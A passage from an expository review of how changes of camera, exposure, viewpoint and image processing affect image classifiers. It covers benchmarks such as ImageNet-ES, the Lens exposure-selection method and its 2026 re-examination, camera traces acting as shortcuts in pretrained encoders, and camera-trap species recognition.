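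Noise can also break the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the fit was poor, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Noise in a raw sensor reading is also largely independent from pixel to pixel. In-distribution accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on images from a noisier camera, although the camera's processing alters the noise.

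A downward slope means that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy do worst after the shift. This can happen when models rely on shortcuts, features that predict the label only in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Relying on the tubes raises accuracy on X-rays that show them and lowers it on patients who have not yet been treated. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the slope.

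Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong upward line is a sign that a test's shift does not make shortcuts harmful, so the test cannot reveal which models rely on them. If the shift did make a shortcut harmful, the models that relied on it most would gain in-distribution accuracy and lose shifted accuracy. The researchers found strong upward lines in most of the leading benchmarks, which would explain why methods designed to remove shortcuts rarely beat ordinary training there. The line can still predict accuracy for a new camera if the shortcuts still work.

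An upward line can also come from mixing different kinds of pictures. Suppose that a better in-distribution model raises accuracy from 75% to 88% on four-fifths of the shifted pictures but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 72% to 78.4%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches a test set for pictures on which the trend reverses. In widely used benchmarks, such pictures sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test set. Such a search will always find some pictures that fit by chance, so the size of the subsets and the recognizable content their pictures shared are stronger evidence than the reversal alone. For instance, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central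 chest cavity, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

### Scoring the same picture before and after

All the measures so far compare totals. In a paired evaluation, the developer tests a model on the same item before and after the change and records what happened to each answer. ImageNetV2 doesn't allow this because its pictures are new, but two cameras on the same tripod do. Suppose a developer tries two replacement cameras on 1,000 objects:

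| | New camera A | New camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 780 | 680 |
| Right before, wrong after | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong before and after | 200 | 100 |
| Accuracy before | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after | 78% | 78% |

Both cameras lower accuracy by two points. But with camera B, the model fails on 15% of the objects it used to recognize, compared with 2.5% with camera A. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because, with camera B, the model also recognizes 100 objects it used to miss, which offsets most of the 120 it now gets wrong. Someone who had checked the model on their own mugs and staplers would notice the difference immediately.

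Pairing also shows how reliable the two-point drop is. The drop's standard error, the typical size of a chance variation, is 0.4 points for camera A and 1.5 for camera B. So the drop with A is clearly real, but the drop with B could easily be chance, even though B changed far more answers.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, further divide the last kind of outcome by whether the model repeats its wrong answer or gives a new one. They also track confidence. A model may still label a picture correctly while its confidence falls below the level a system requires to accept the answer, and accuracy does not measure this loss.

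They then asked whether corrupting pictures in software can show which ones a classifier will get wrong with a real camera. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that Baek and colleagues had rephotographed from screens and prints (ImageNet-ES and a related set), and gave 44 classifiers software-corrupted versions of the originals. For each classifier, they took the pictures it had labelled correctly in their original form and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right label under corruption. Under the milder conditions, the 20% of pictures with the lowest average probability accounted for 67% of the failures on photographs of screens and 45% of those on photographs of prints. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the original picture found 58% and 36%, and picking at random would find about 20%.

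This is compatible with the weak correlation that Taori and colleagues found. They tested whether the models that best resist synthetic corruption also best resist natural shifts, whereas Wei and colleagues compared different pictures using the same model. Corruptions can be a poor way to choose between two networks and still help a developer decide which objects to photograph first with the new camera.

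## Experiments that vary only the camera or its settings

Office gives only a rough idea of how much a camera matters, because the objects or the angles change along with it. Other researchers have kept the scene still and varied the exposure settings, the device or the camera's position. In their experiments, a bad exposure could reduce a network's accuracy by more than half, while swapping one ordinary camera for another seems to reduce it by a few percentage points. However, some of the largest drops come from a benchmark whose results changed when another group rebuilt it in 2026.

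### Photographing a screen

Baek and colleagues made ImageNet-ES in a darkened room with a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on the screen and photographed each with the lamps on and with the lamps off. In each lighting state they took five shots on auto exposure, where the camera adjusts its settings automatically, and then one shot at every combination in a grid of ISO, shutter and aperture settings. The grid had 64 combinations for the 1,000 validation pictures and 27 for the 1,000 test pictures, for a total of 202,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy on the test pictures, in per cent.

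| Network | Original files | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 lost 54 points under auto exposure but only 6 at the best setting, with the same pictures, screen, camera and room. The change in exposure therefore accounts for 48 of the 54 points, and photographing a screen is not the main reason for the loss. OpenCLIP-h, a much larger network of the CLIP type, lost 16 points under auto exposure and none at the best setting.

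Baek and colleagues picked the "best" setting after seeing the accuracy on the test pictures. With only 27 candidates, luck probably added no more than two or three percentage points to that setting's accuracy. A more serious problem is that a developer with a new camera would need labelled photographs from the same room to find this setting.

The grid also covers a far wider range of settings than ordinary photography requires. The brightest setting produces a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest (a factor of 64 from the ISO, 250 from the shutter and 10 from the aperture), so some shots are bound to be much too dark or much too bright. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) notes that the ISO values of the validation photographs run from 200 to 12,800, compared with 50 to 3,200 in a collection of Flickr photographs. An average over the whole grid is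 therefore a poor guide to performance in everyday use.

Oddly, ResNet-50 did worse with auto exposure than at an average setting from such a grid. One reason may be that auto exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like. Baek and colleagues found that some of the photographs from the best settings looked too light for people to make out the object easily. The camera may also have chosen a poor exposure for a bright screen in a dark room. It did compensate for the lamps, since switching them on or off changed accuracy by 2 to 4 points under auto exposure and by as much as 18 points at a fixed setting.

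### Software alterations and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

If bad exposures cause the errors, training on pictures with artificially altered brightness, colour and texture might prevent them. Baek and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 further on several versions of the same ImageNet pictures. They made the heavy alterations with two methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, along with simpler changes to colour and contrast.

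| Pictures used for further training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Also heavily altered in software | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half replaced by ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Both | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

The heavy alterations added 6 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the real photographs. This fits the weak link Taori and colleagues found between robustness to synthetic and natural shifts. Real photographs added 6 points on ImageNet-ES. These were taken with the same camera in the same room as the test photographs, but with different settings, so the gain may not carry over to another camera.

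A detector that flags unusable pictures would be another safeguard. Baek and colleagues compared five detectors of unfamiliar inputs, testing whether each accepted the photographs that the network labelled correctly and rejected the others. The oldest, MSP, uses the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top label. MSP and two related methods did consistently better than the two newest, ViM and ASH. ViM was the best of the five at spotting pictures of new classes, but it accepted many photographs taken at settings where the network's accuracy was close to zero. A developer who chose a detector for how well it spots new classes could therefore end up with one that accepts nearly black frames.

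The comparison suits MSP because confidence is meant to track whether a label is right. It doesn't show that MSP can detect a change of camera. If the new camera's pictures are easy to label, confidence should stay high and MSP will correctly accept them.

### Choosing the exposure by confidence

If the right exposure matters so much, a system could look for it while it is running. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, proposed a method called Lens that needs no labels and no retraining:

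1. The camera takes several shots of the same scene at different settings.
2. The network labels every shot.
3. The system keeps the label from the shot with the highest confidence and discards the rest.

The researchers tested Lens on ImageNet-ES, which contains photographs of a screen, and on a new collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. For the new collection, they printed 1,000 pictures on plastic banners, which reflect light instead of emitting it, and took 192,000 photographs of them under six kinds of lighting. Averaged over twelve networks, Lens raised accuracy from 59.8% under auto exposure to 85.6% on the screen photographs, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints. A small network with Lens was more accurate than a network fifty times its size with auto exposure.

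The one fixed setting that worked best on average across all the networks and both collections gave ResNet-50 only 49.5% on the screen photographs, compared with 80.1% from a setting picked for those photographs alone. A developer who tunes a camera once in the laboratory may therefore gain little when the scene changes.

Confidence was a much better guide to exposure than the newer detectors. With ResNet-18, choosing the shot by confidence gave 73.8% accuracy on the screen photographs, while choosing by the score of ViM or three other detectors gave between 47% and 53%. Adapting the network instead of the exposure also worked poorly. Three methods that adjust batch normalization to the new pictures, much as AdaBN does, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the auto-exposed screen photographs from 39% to between 31% and 34%, though they raised it on the prints from 13% to between 16% and 20%. These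 methods rescale the network's features, which cannot restore lettering that the sensor recorded as pure white.

Lens takes time, however, and the scene must not change between shots. Taking all 27 shots took 2.4 seconds in total. Using only the 18 with the fastest shutter speeds cut this to 0.16 seconds. ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs stayed the same, but its accuracy on the prints fell from 35% to 25%.

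A network can also be very confident in a wrong label, and Lens then picks the wrong shot. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore kept several shots whose internal features most resembled those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and took a vote among the network's answers on them. CLIP labelled 87.6% of the original files correctly. On the screen photographs it scored 49.0% with auto exposure, 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with voting. On the prints the figures were 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. Im and colleagues also tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each picture, using software to vary the brightness and colour of the auto-exposed shots. These methods lowered accuracy or left it about the same.

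### The 2026 re-examination

All these gains are measured against auto exposure, so they depend on how badly it did. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, checked whether auto exposure does as badly in another setup. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures in ImageNet-ES-Diverse and photographed them in a dark room with a different camera, at five light levels and the same 27 settings.

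They did this in four ways. In the first, which follows the published description of the original most closely, a typical picture was about 2 centimetres wide on a white page and the camera captured the whole page. The second used the same prints but zoomed in. The third used prints 13 centimetres wide without zoom, and the fourth added zoom. Finally, Yuan and colleagues photographed four scale models (a dog, a frog and two cars) instead of prints, under three kinds of lighting. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the twelve network configurations.

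| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Best exposure for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released photographs of the same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small prints | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large prints | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Real objects | 62.5 | 51.4 | 97.9 |

Lens led by 21 points on the released photographs but was level or slightly behind in all four rebuilt versions. The choice of pictures can't explain this difference, because all five rows use the same 20. Enlarging the prints raised accuracy under auto exposure by 32 points, more than Lens had gained on the original benchmark. Print size is unrelated to the camera's exposure settings or the light. These figures are averages, and individual networks varied. ResNet-50 still did better with Lens in three of the four rebuilt versions,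 while the largest DINOv2 network did worse with it in all four.

Yuan and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the difference:

- The released photographs look blurrier than the new ones, perhaps because of the printing, the focus or the cropping. Lost detail could make the task harder and also change which shots get high confidence.
- The original camera may have set its exposure for the whole frame. If most of the frame was white page, the small picture in the middle would come out too dark.
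- The lighting differed, although neither group seems to have arranged lights to defeat auto exposure.
- The cameras and lenses differed, and each manufacturer has its own rules for automatic settings and processing.

They could not test any of these explanations because they had neither the original uncropped photographs nor the files used for printing. The second fits how dark the released pictures look. But the small prints in the first rebuilt version also sat on a mostly white page, and auto exposure did about as well as Lens there. If metering is the cause, the two cameras must have metered differently.

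The test with real objects is much too small to show whether Lens helps in practice. Four objects under three lights make twelve cases per network, so auto exposure's 11-point lead means it got about 7.5 cases right on average and Lens about 6.2. The 97.9% in the last column is even less informative, because it counts a case as correct if any of 288 exposures led to a correct label, and any of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds and other dog classes is accepted for the dog. A program that picked one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random for every shot would score about 88% by this rule.

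The same column is more convincing for the prints, where there were 27 exposures and 200 classes. Random guessing would score about 13% there, and choosing the best exposure for each picture beat auto exposure by 8 to 25 points. Better exposures than the automatic one therefore existed for many of the prints, but the network's confidence did not reliably identify them. Nobody has yet tested the voting method of Im and colleagues in this way, or rebuilt the screen version of the benchmark in the same way.

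### Real objects and a depth camera

In *SenseShift6D*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025) photographed six household objects directly, rather than on prints or screens, with a camera that records both colour and depth. For each pose of an object, they kept the camera still and varied the exposure time, gain, depth mode and lamp brightness. The task was to estimate the object's exact position and orientation, as a robot must before it can grasp something.

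Three of the systems tested had trained on the same six objects under default conditions. With the lamps at their usual brightness and the camera on auto exposure, these systems got 91% to 97% of the poses right to within 5% of the object's diameter. When the lamps' brightness varied, they lost 7 to 10 percentage points, even though the camera could still adjust its exposure. At randomly chosen manual settings, they got only 41% to 53% right. Auto exposure was therefore a sensible default here, unlike in the photographs of the screen.

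Han and colleagues then tested three general systems that had not been trained on the objects. The best single setting for all scenes improved their average score by only 0.9 points over the default, but choosing the best setting for each scene improved it by 16.2 points. The 16.2-point gain is again an upper limit, because it counts a scene as solved if any of the available settings gave a correct pose. They also tried a rule that a real robot could use, which keeps the setting whose estimated pose agrees best with the measured depth. In a related test of the same systems, this rule gained 1 to 7 points, while a perfect choice would have gained 18 to 21. The experiments used only six objects, each alone against a plain background, so the effects may differ in size on a cluttered desk.

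### Moving the camera instead

To study viewpoint shift, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) built a simulated driving dataset called CamShift, described in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. Each simulated car carried two sets of six cameras that recorded the same traffic at the same moments. One set was positioned as on a large SUV, and the other as on a subcompact car, with the cameras 50 centimetres lower and closer together. Both sets had the same lenses and resolution, so only the viewpoint differed.

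The researchers trained six object detectors on images from one set of cameras and tested them on images from the other. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. On average, the detectors scored 19.6 points lower than detectors trained and tested on the same cameras. The drop was about as large whichever set was used for training, so it happened because the detectors had specialized to one set of camera positions, not because the lower cameras had a poorer view of the road.

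The design of the detector made a large difference. The two versions of BEVFormer lost only about 7 points on average, while StreamPETR lost 37. BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into a fixed grid and uses each camera's known position to calculate where a point on the grid should appear in each picture, so the calculation takes account of any change in the cameras' positions. StreamPETR starts from a set of guesses about objects and refines them with rules learned in training, and Embacher and colleagues think these rules were fitted too closely to the original viewpoint.

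They also found a partial remedy. From the SUV recordings, they built a three-dimensional model of each scene, rendered what the subcompact's cameras would have recorded, and trained new detectors on the rendered images. This reduced the average loss on the subcompact's cameras from 18.5 points to 7.8. The method requires knowing the new camera positions in advance, and they ran the whole experiment in a simulator, without real sensor noise.

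### How much to credit to the device

With a reasonable exposure and the same scene, changing the device seems to lower accuracy by between 0 and about 7 points. The loss was 2 to 7 points in the comparison of SLR and webcam pictures in Office. Showing pictures on a screen and photographing them with a second camera lowered accuracy by only 0 to 6 points at the best settings for the four networks in the first table. Losses of 20 to 50 points also occur with the scene unchanged, but they result from a poor exposure for that scene, which the same camera could often have avoided. They should be counted as an effect of changing the device only if the new device exposes badly.

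In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and gave all the phones' photographs to the same network. Its accuracy ranged only from 59% to 64% across the phones. Yet for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Some of this disagreement is chance, since two photographs taken a second apart by the same untouched phone can get different labels, but they found much less disagreement within a phone than between phones.

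They traced part of the disagreement to how the image is processed after the sensor captures it. They converted the same raw files to pictures with two different programs, to imitate two phones' image processors. Accuracy was 55% with one and 50% with the other, and 14% of the pictures were classified correctly with only one of the two. Saving the files at three levels of JPEG quality changed whether 8% of the pictures were classified correctly, although accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. The phones' main processors and operating systems made no noticeable difference.

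The background can matter as much as the camera. For *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*, Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024) photographed five cups and mugs with six webcams, at five distances and against three backgrounds, and classified the pictures with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Three of the webcams had nearly the same field of view. Against a plain background, the classifier's top label was the same for any two of these webcams in 81% to 86% of the pictures, but against the busiest background it was the same in only 37% to 51%. The classifier labeled one vessel "cup" in 58% of one webcam's pictures and never "coffee mug", while with another webcam it labeled the same vessel "cup" in 2% and "coffee mug" in 40%.

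These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. ImageNet treats cups and coffee mugs as different classes, and Brown and colleagues chose not to decide which vessel was which, so many of the disagreements are between two defensible answers. They also took only one picture of each combination, so the results don't show how often two pictures of the same scene from the same webcam would get different labels. These limitations don't as easily explain why agreement fell as the background filled up. That drop suggests that a developer who compares two cameras on a bare table will underestimate how often they lead to different labels on a real desk.

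## When the camera is a clue to the class

Changing the camera can cause errors even when every object in the new pictures is easy to see. If one camera took most of the training pictures of a class, a model can lower its loss by recognizing the camera as well as the object. It will then make mistakes when the same camera photographs something else.

### How a camera becomes a shortcut

The camera is then a shortcut, like the chest tubes in the X-rays of collapsed lungs. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of mug and stapler photos, and a phone took 90% of the mug photos while an SLR took 90% of the stapler photos. A rule that uses only traces of the camera, such as the phone's sharpening, is right 90% of the time. If the phone later takes all the pictures, the rule labels everything a mug and is right half the time. If the two cameras swap roles, it is right 10% of the time.

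A network would probably combine the trace with the object's shape. If shape and trace are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a mug against a stapler as

P(mug | x) / P(stapler | x) = [P(shape | mug) / P(shape | stapler)] × [P(trace | mug) / P(trace | stapler)].

The outline of a half-hidden stapler might be four times as common among staplers as among mugs, so the first ratio is 1/4. If the phone took the picture, the second ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favor of a mug, a 69% chance, so "mug" is the best answer for the training data. But if the phone photographs both classes equally often, the second ratio is 1, and the same picture has an 80% chance of showing a stapler. A clear outline that is a thousand times as common among staplers would make "stapler" the best answer in both cases, so the shortcut mainly affects pictures in which the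 object is hard to recognize.

Testing on held-out pictures from the same collection doesn't reveal the fault, because the link between phone and mug holds in those pictures too. Worst-group accuracy would reveal it if someone had recorded which camera took each picture.

Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) warn in *DataS³* that collecting more data can introduce new shortcuts. They describe an ecologist who wants to detect invasive rodents in pictures from the Channel Islands, where conservationists have already removed most of the rodents. Few pictures of them exist, so the ecologist might add some from the mainland. If nearly all the rodents in the combined set came from mainland cameras, for example, a model could learn to associate rodents with those cameras and their surroundings, and then miss rodents on the islands.

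Hospitals face the same problem. Their images look different because their scanners and tissue stains differ, and some hospitals see far more cases of a disease than others. If a cancer centre supplied most of the tumours in the training data, traces of its scanner would predict a tumour, and a model that relied on them might overlook tumours in images from elsewhere. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with realistic shifts, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals. The patients, staining and scanner can all change at once at a new hospital, so the uneven results that Miller and colleagues found on Camelyon17 do not show how much the scanner contributed.

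### Camera traces in image encoders

Many recognition systems now train only a small classifier on top of an encoder, a large pretrained network that turns pictures into features. The classifier can use any trace of the camera that the encoder keeps. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* reports tests of 47 encoders. Twenty-four were image–text models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. Eleven were trained on class labels, and twelve, including DINOv2, were trained without labels or captions.

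The researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the data that cameras store in each file, such as the maker, model and exposure settings. They tested whether a simple linear classifier could recover this information from an encoder's features. Photographers choose different equipment for different subjects, so the classifier might predict a long lens just because the picture shows a distant bird. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognize objects. They also made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets.

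Random guessing among nine camera makers would be right 11% of the time. Every classifier using features from an image–text encoder was right more than 20% of the time, and some were right more than 30% of the time. No encoder trained without labels reached 30%, and some trained on labels stayed below 20%. Exposure, aperture and other settings were also predictable well above chance. The classifiers could not identify a camera reliably, but they saw only the border of each picture. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that the subject of a photograph also helps to reveal the camera, the kind of link that makes a shortcut possible.

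Pictures can also have similar features because they were taken with similar cameras. For a given picture, the researchers looked up the ten others with the closest features. With one large version of CLIP, 70% of these neighbours came from the same type of device as the given picture, either a smartphone or another kind of camera, compared with 53% to 59% for five other encoders. Nothing in the pictures was covered, so part of the similarity may come from their subjects.

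Traces of image processing were easier to detect. The researchers saved pictures with six JPEG settings, all mild enough that people would often see no difference. A linear classifier using features from the best image–text encoders identified the setting more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. It was also more than 80% accurate at distinguishing three levels of sharpening and, in a separate test, three levels of resizing, where chance is 33%.

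### When a trace causes errors

A trace can be harmless, like the camera's logo in the corner of a picture. To find out when a trace does harm, the researchers varied how the processing settings were paired with the classes, and gave each test picture the label of the training pictures with the most similar features.

A calculation shows why the pairing matters. Suppose two pictures of the same class are 1.0 apart, two pictures of different classes are 1.3 apart, and a difference in JPEG setting adds 0.5. These distances are invented, but the last column gives what the researchers found for encoders that are sensitive to processing.

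| Arrangement | Distance to the right class | Distance to a wrong class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: all pictures have the same setting | 1.0 | 1.3 | Baseline |
| All training pictures have a different setting from the test picture | 1.5 | 1.8 | Usually slightly lower |
| Training pictures have random settings | 1.0 or 1.5 | 1.3 or 1.8 | Usually slightly lower |
| Only the right class has the test picture's setting | 1.0 | 1.8 | Higher |
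| Only the wrong classes have the test picture's setting | 1.5 | 1.3 | Much lower |

When all the training pictures differ from the test picture in the same way, they all move further from it, and the right class remains the closest. The standard robustness test, which trains on one kind of picture and tests on another, would therefore have revealed little of the problem. Accuracy falls sharply only when the setting is a clue to the wrong class. JPEG compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the method of interpolation made little difference. Image–text encoders were affected most and encoders trained without labels least.

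The last two arrangements are extreme because they require a different training set for every test picture. A nearest-neighbour classifier also cannot learn to ignore a feature, whereas a trained classifier could learn to ignore the JPEG setting if the setting varied independently of the class in the training data. If the setting were correlated with the class, the trained classifier would probably learn to use it, as in the example of the phone and the mugs.

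These experiments altered the processing in software. To test real cameras, the researchers made PairCams, a set of 730 scenes that they photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older camera, usually a compact model. They took both pictures from the same angle, without flash and with automatic exposure and white balance, so the pictures in each pair differed mainly because of sensor shift.

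Each encoder then had to find the matching picture. If it was given a phone's picture of a scene, for instance, the right answer was always the older camera's picture of the same scene. The wrong answers were pictures of other scenes, taken either all by older cameras or all by phones. All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the picture they had to match. Some fell from almost perfect to below 85%. The image–text encoders again lost the most.

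The camera changed between the two matching pictures in both versions of the test, so that change alone can't explain the loss. The versions differed in whether the camera type favoured the wrong answers. However, the test has a narrower goal than object recognition. Only one picture was correct, whereas a classifier identifying a mug can use many training pictures of mugs.

Image–text encoders may have this weakness partly because their developers usually train them on lightly altered pictures. DINOv2 is trained on heavily altered copies of each picture, which discourages it from keeping traces of processing. Training a CLIP-type model with heavy alterations, rather than without them, greatly reduced both the traces of processing and their effect on classification, but reduced the traces of cameras less consistently. The difference in alterations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP,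 another image–text model, retains less information about JPEG settings even though it was trained without heavy alterations.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place outdoors, where heat or movement triggers it. Its pictures nearly always show the same rocks and trees, so the background identifies the camera. Each place also has its own mix of animals. If one trap mostly photographs coyotes, a model can learn to associate the rocks in that trap's pictures with coyotes.

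Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how well recognition carries over to new camera traps. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The species were broadly the same across locations because all were in one region. They trained networks on pictures from ten locations and tested them both there and at nine others. At the ten training locations, they used pictures from even days for training and odd days for testing, so that both sets covered the same seasons.

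The table gives error rates in per cent for a network pretrained on ImageNet, with empty pictures left out. The cropped pictures show only the area inside a box that people drew around the animal.

| | Familiar locations | New locations | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 |

Errors more than doubled in both cases. Biologists often resolve a difficult picture by looking at others from the same burst, so Beery and colleagues also tried a more lenient measure, which counted a burst as correct if the network labelled any one of its pictures correctly. By this measure, the error rate for cropped pictures still rose from 5.5% at familiar locations to 12.1% at new ones. However, the results at familiar locations may overstate the networks' accuracy, because a test picture could show the same animal that had passed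 the camera the day before.

They also tried a method similar to DANN and saw no improvement. This may be because the mix of species differs between locations, which can make alignment hurt performance.

A larger collection, iWildCam, became one of the ten datasets in *WILDS*. It has 203,029 pictures from 323 traps in several countries, and the test pictures come from different traps than the training pictures. Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance and left out others in which it didn't, including one of driving scenes from different places. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing methods on hard shifts, but not for estimating how often a new camera hurts performance.

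Hulkund and colleagues later used iWildCam to study which training pictures suit a particular region. They kept only pictures from cameras within 100 kilometres of where the model would be used, and dropped species that do not occur there. Across the five applications they studied, models trained on hand-chosen sets like this performed up to 51.3% better than models trained on all the available data. For the camera traps, this selection changes both the animals and the scenery, so an improvement does not show which change mattered.

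### Wildlife cameras that stay in place

Ecologists often care less about new locations than about one location over months or years. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, introduced StreamTrap, a benchmark of 546 traps that each recorded for at least six months. They divided each trap's pictures into periods of about 30 days or more and cropped them around the animals, leaving a margin of background. They tested BioCLIP 2, an image–text model trained on pictures of living things. The model compares a picture's features with those of each species' name and needs no training pictures from the trap.

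BioCLIP 2 was more than 90% accurate at 161 camera traps, but only 50% to 80% at 162 others. Each figure is an average of the accuracies for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The figures apply only if the ecologist can supply a list of the species at the site.

The obvious remedy is to train the model further on labelled pictures from the site. Jeon and colleagues did this at 20 sites chosen to include easy and hard ones. After each period they retrained the model on all the labelled pictures so far, then tested it on the next period.

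| Model | Average accuracy at 20 sites (%) |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without retraining | 75.8 |
| Ordinary retraining on past pictures | 53.2 |
| Better recipe, past pictures only | 82.2 |
| Better recipe, training pictures from all periods | 90.4 |

Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy at all 20 sites. The better recipe raised average accuracy above the original model's, but did worse than the original at five sites. The last row is an upper reference point, because in practice a model can't be trained on future pictures.

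Changes over time explain only part of the failure. When Jeon and colleagues retrained the model in the ordinary way on labelled pictures from all periods, it still did worse than the original model at 214 of the 546 traps. They attribute this largely to an uneven mix of species. At a typical trap, the two most common species account for about 71% of the pictures, and retraining biases the model towards them.

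The better recipe has two parts. LoRA leaves the original network unchanged and trains only small additions to it, which helps to preserve what the network already knows. Balanced softmax corrects for the uneven mix of species. If η(c) is the model's score for species c, and n(c) is the number of training pictures of that species, the probability used in training is

P(y | x) = n(y) · exp(η(y)) / Σ n(c) · exp(η(c)), summed over the species c.

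The counts n(c) account for how common each species is, so the scores do not have to. In use, the model drops the counts and picks the species with the highest score. This is the label shift correction for a target in which every species is equally common.

Correcting for the uneven species mix with balanced softmax was not enough on its own. In a comparison at 20 traps with training pictures from all periods, ordinary retraining scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%. So accuracy depends on addressing both the uneven species mix and the damage that retraining the whole network can do.

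Knowing a site's species is very useful in itself. At ten traps, the original BioCLIP 2 scored 82.5% when it chose from the species on the site's list, but 37.8% when it chose from all 1,096 in the benchmark. The model retrained with the better recipe fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%, presumably because it had learned which animals to expect. A camera's usual animals can be a useful clue at a fixed site, but they become a shortcut when the model moves to another site or a rare animal appears. When the researchers added rare species, which may be the ones ecologists most want to find, to the test at the same ten traps, the model retrained on all periods scored 66.8%, below the original's 73.1%.

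It is also hard to tell when retraining will help. Jeon and colleagues assembled cases in which updating the model helped half the time, and tried to predict from unlabelled pictures whether to update. One rule used the model's confidence, and another used the distance between new and old pictures in CLIP's features. Both were right 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

### Species, background or sensor?

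Part of the loss at camera traps comes from label shift, a change in how often each species appears. Jeon and colleagues measured this change between successive periods by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share of the pictures. If coyotes go from 80% to 50% of the pictures and deer from 20% to 50%, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.12 at one trap they illustrate and 0.77 at another. This measure requires labels and does not capture changes in the scenery.

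Label shift probably explains little of the overall loss of accuracy in Terra Incognita, because the total mix of species was similar at the familiar and the new locations. But the mix can differ greatly between individual traps. A model that has learned to associate one kind of rock with coyotes may fail at a trap where similar rocks appear with bobcats.

Some very large drops in accuracy involve animals that the model never saw in training, which reweighting for label shift cannot correct. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes sharp drops in new regions to both new backgrounds and unseen species. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP trained on African camera-trap images fell from 84.8% accuracy to 16.2% on American ones. The Serengeti and the American Southwest have mostly different animals,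 so this drop is very weak evidence about the effect of changing cameras.

The cropped pictures in Terra Incognita give a rough idea of the effect of the background. Cropping reduced the increase in errors from 22.0 to 11.4 points, so the background may account for about half of it. However, cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to find it, and some background remains inside the box. The proportional increase in errors was larger for cropped pictures (140%) than for whole ones (115%).

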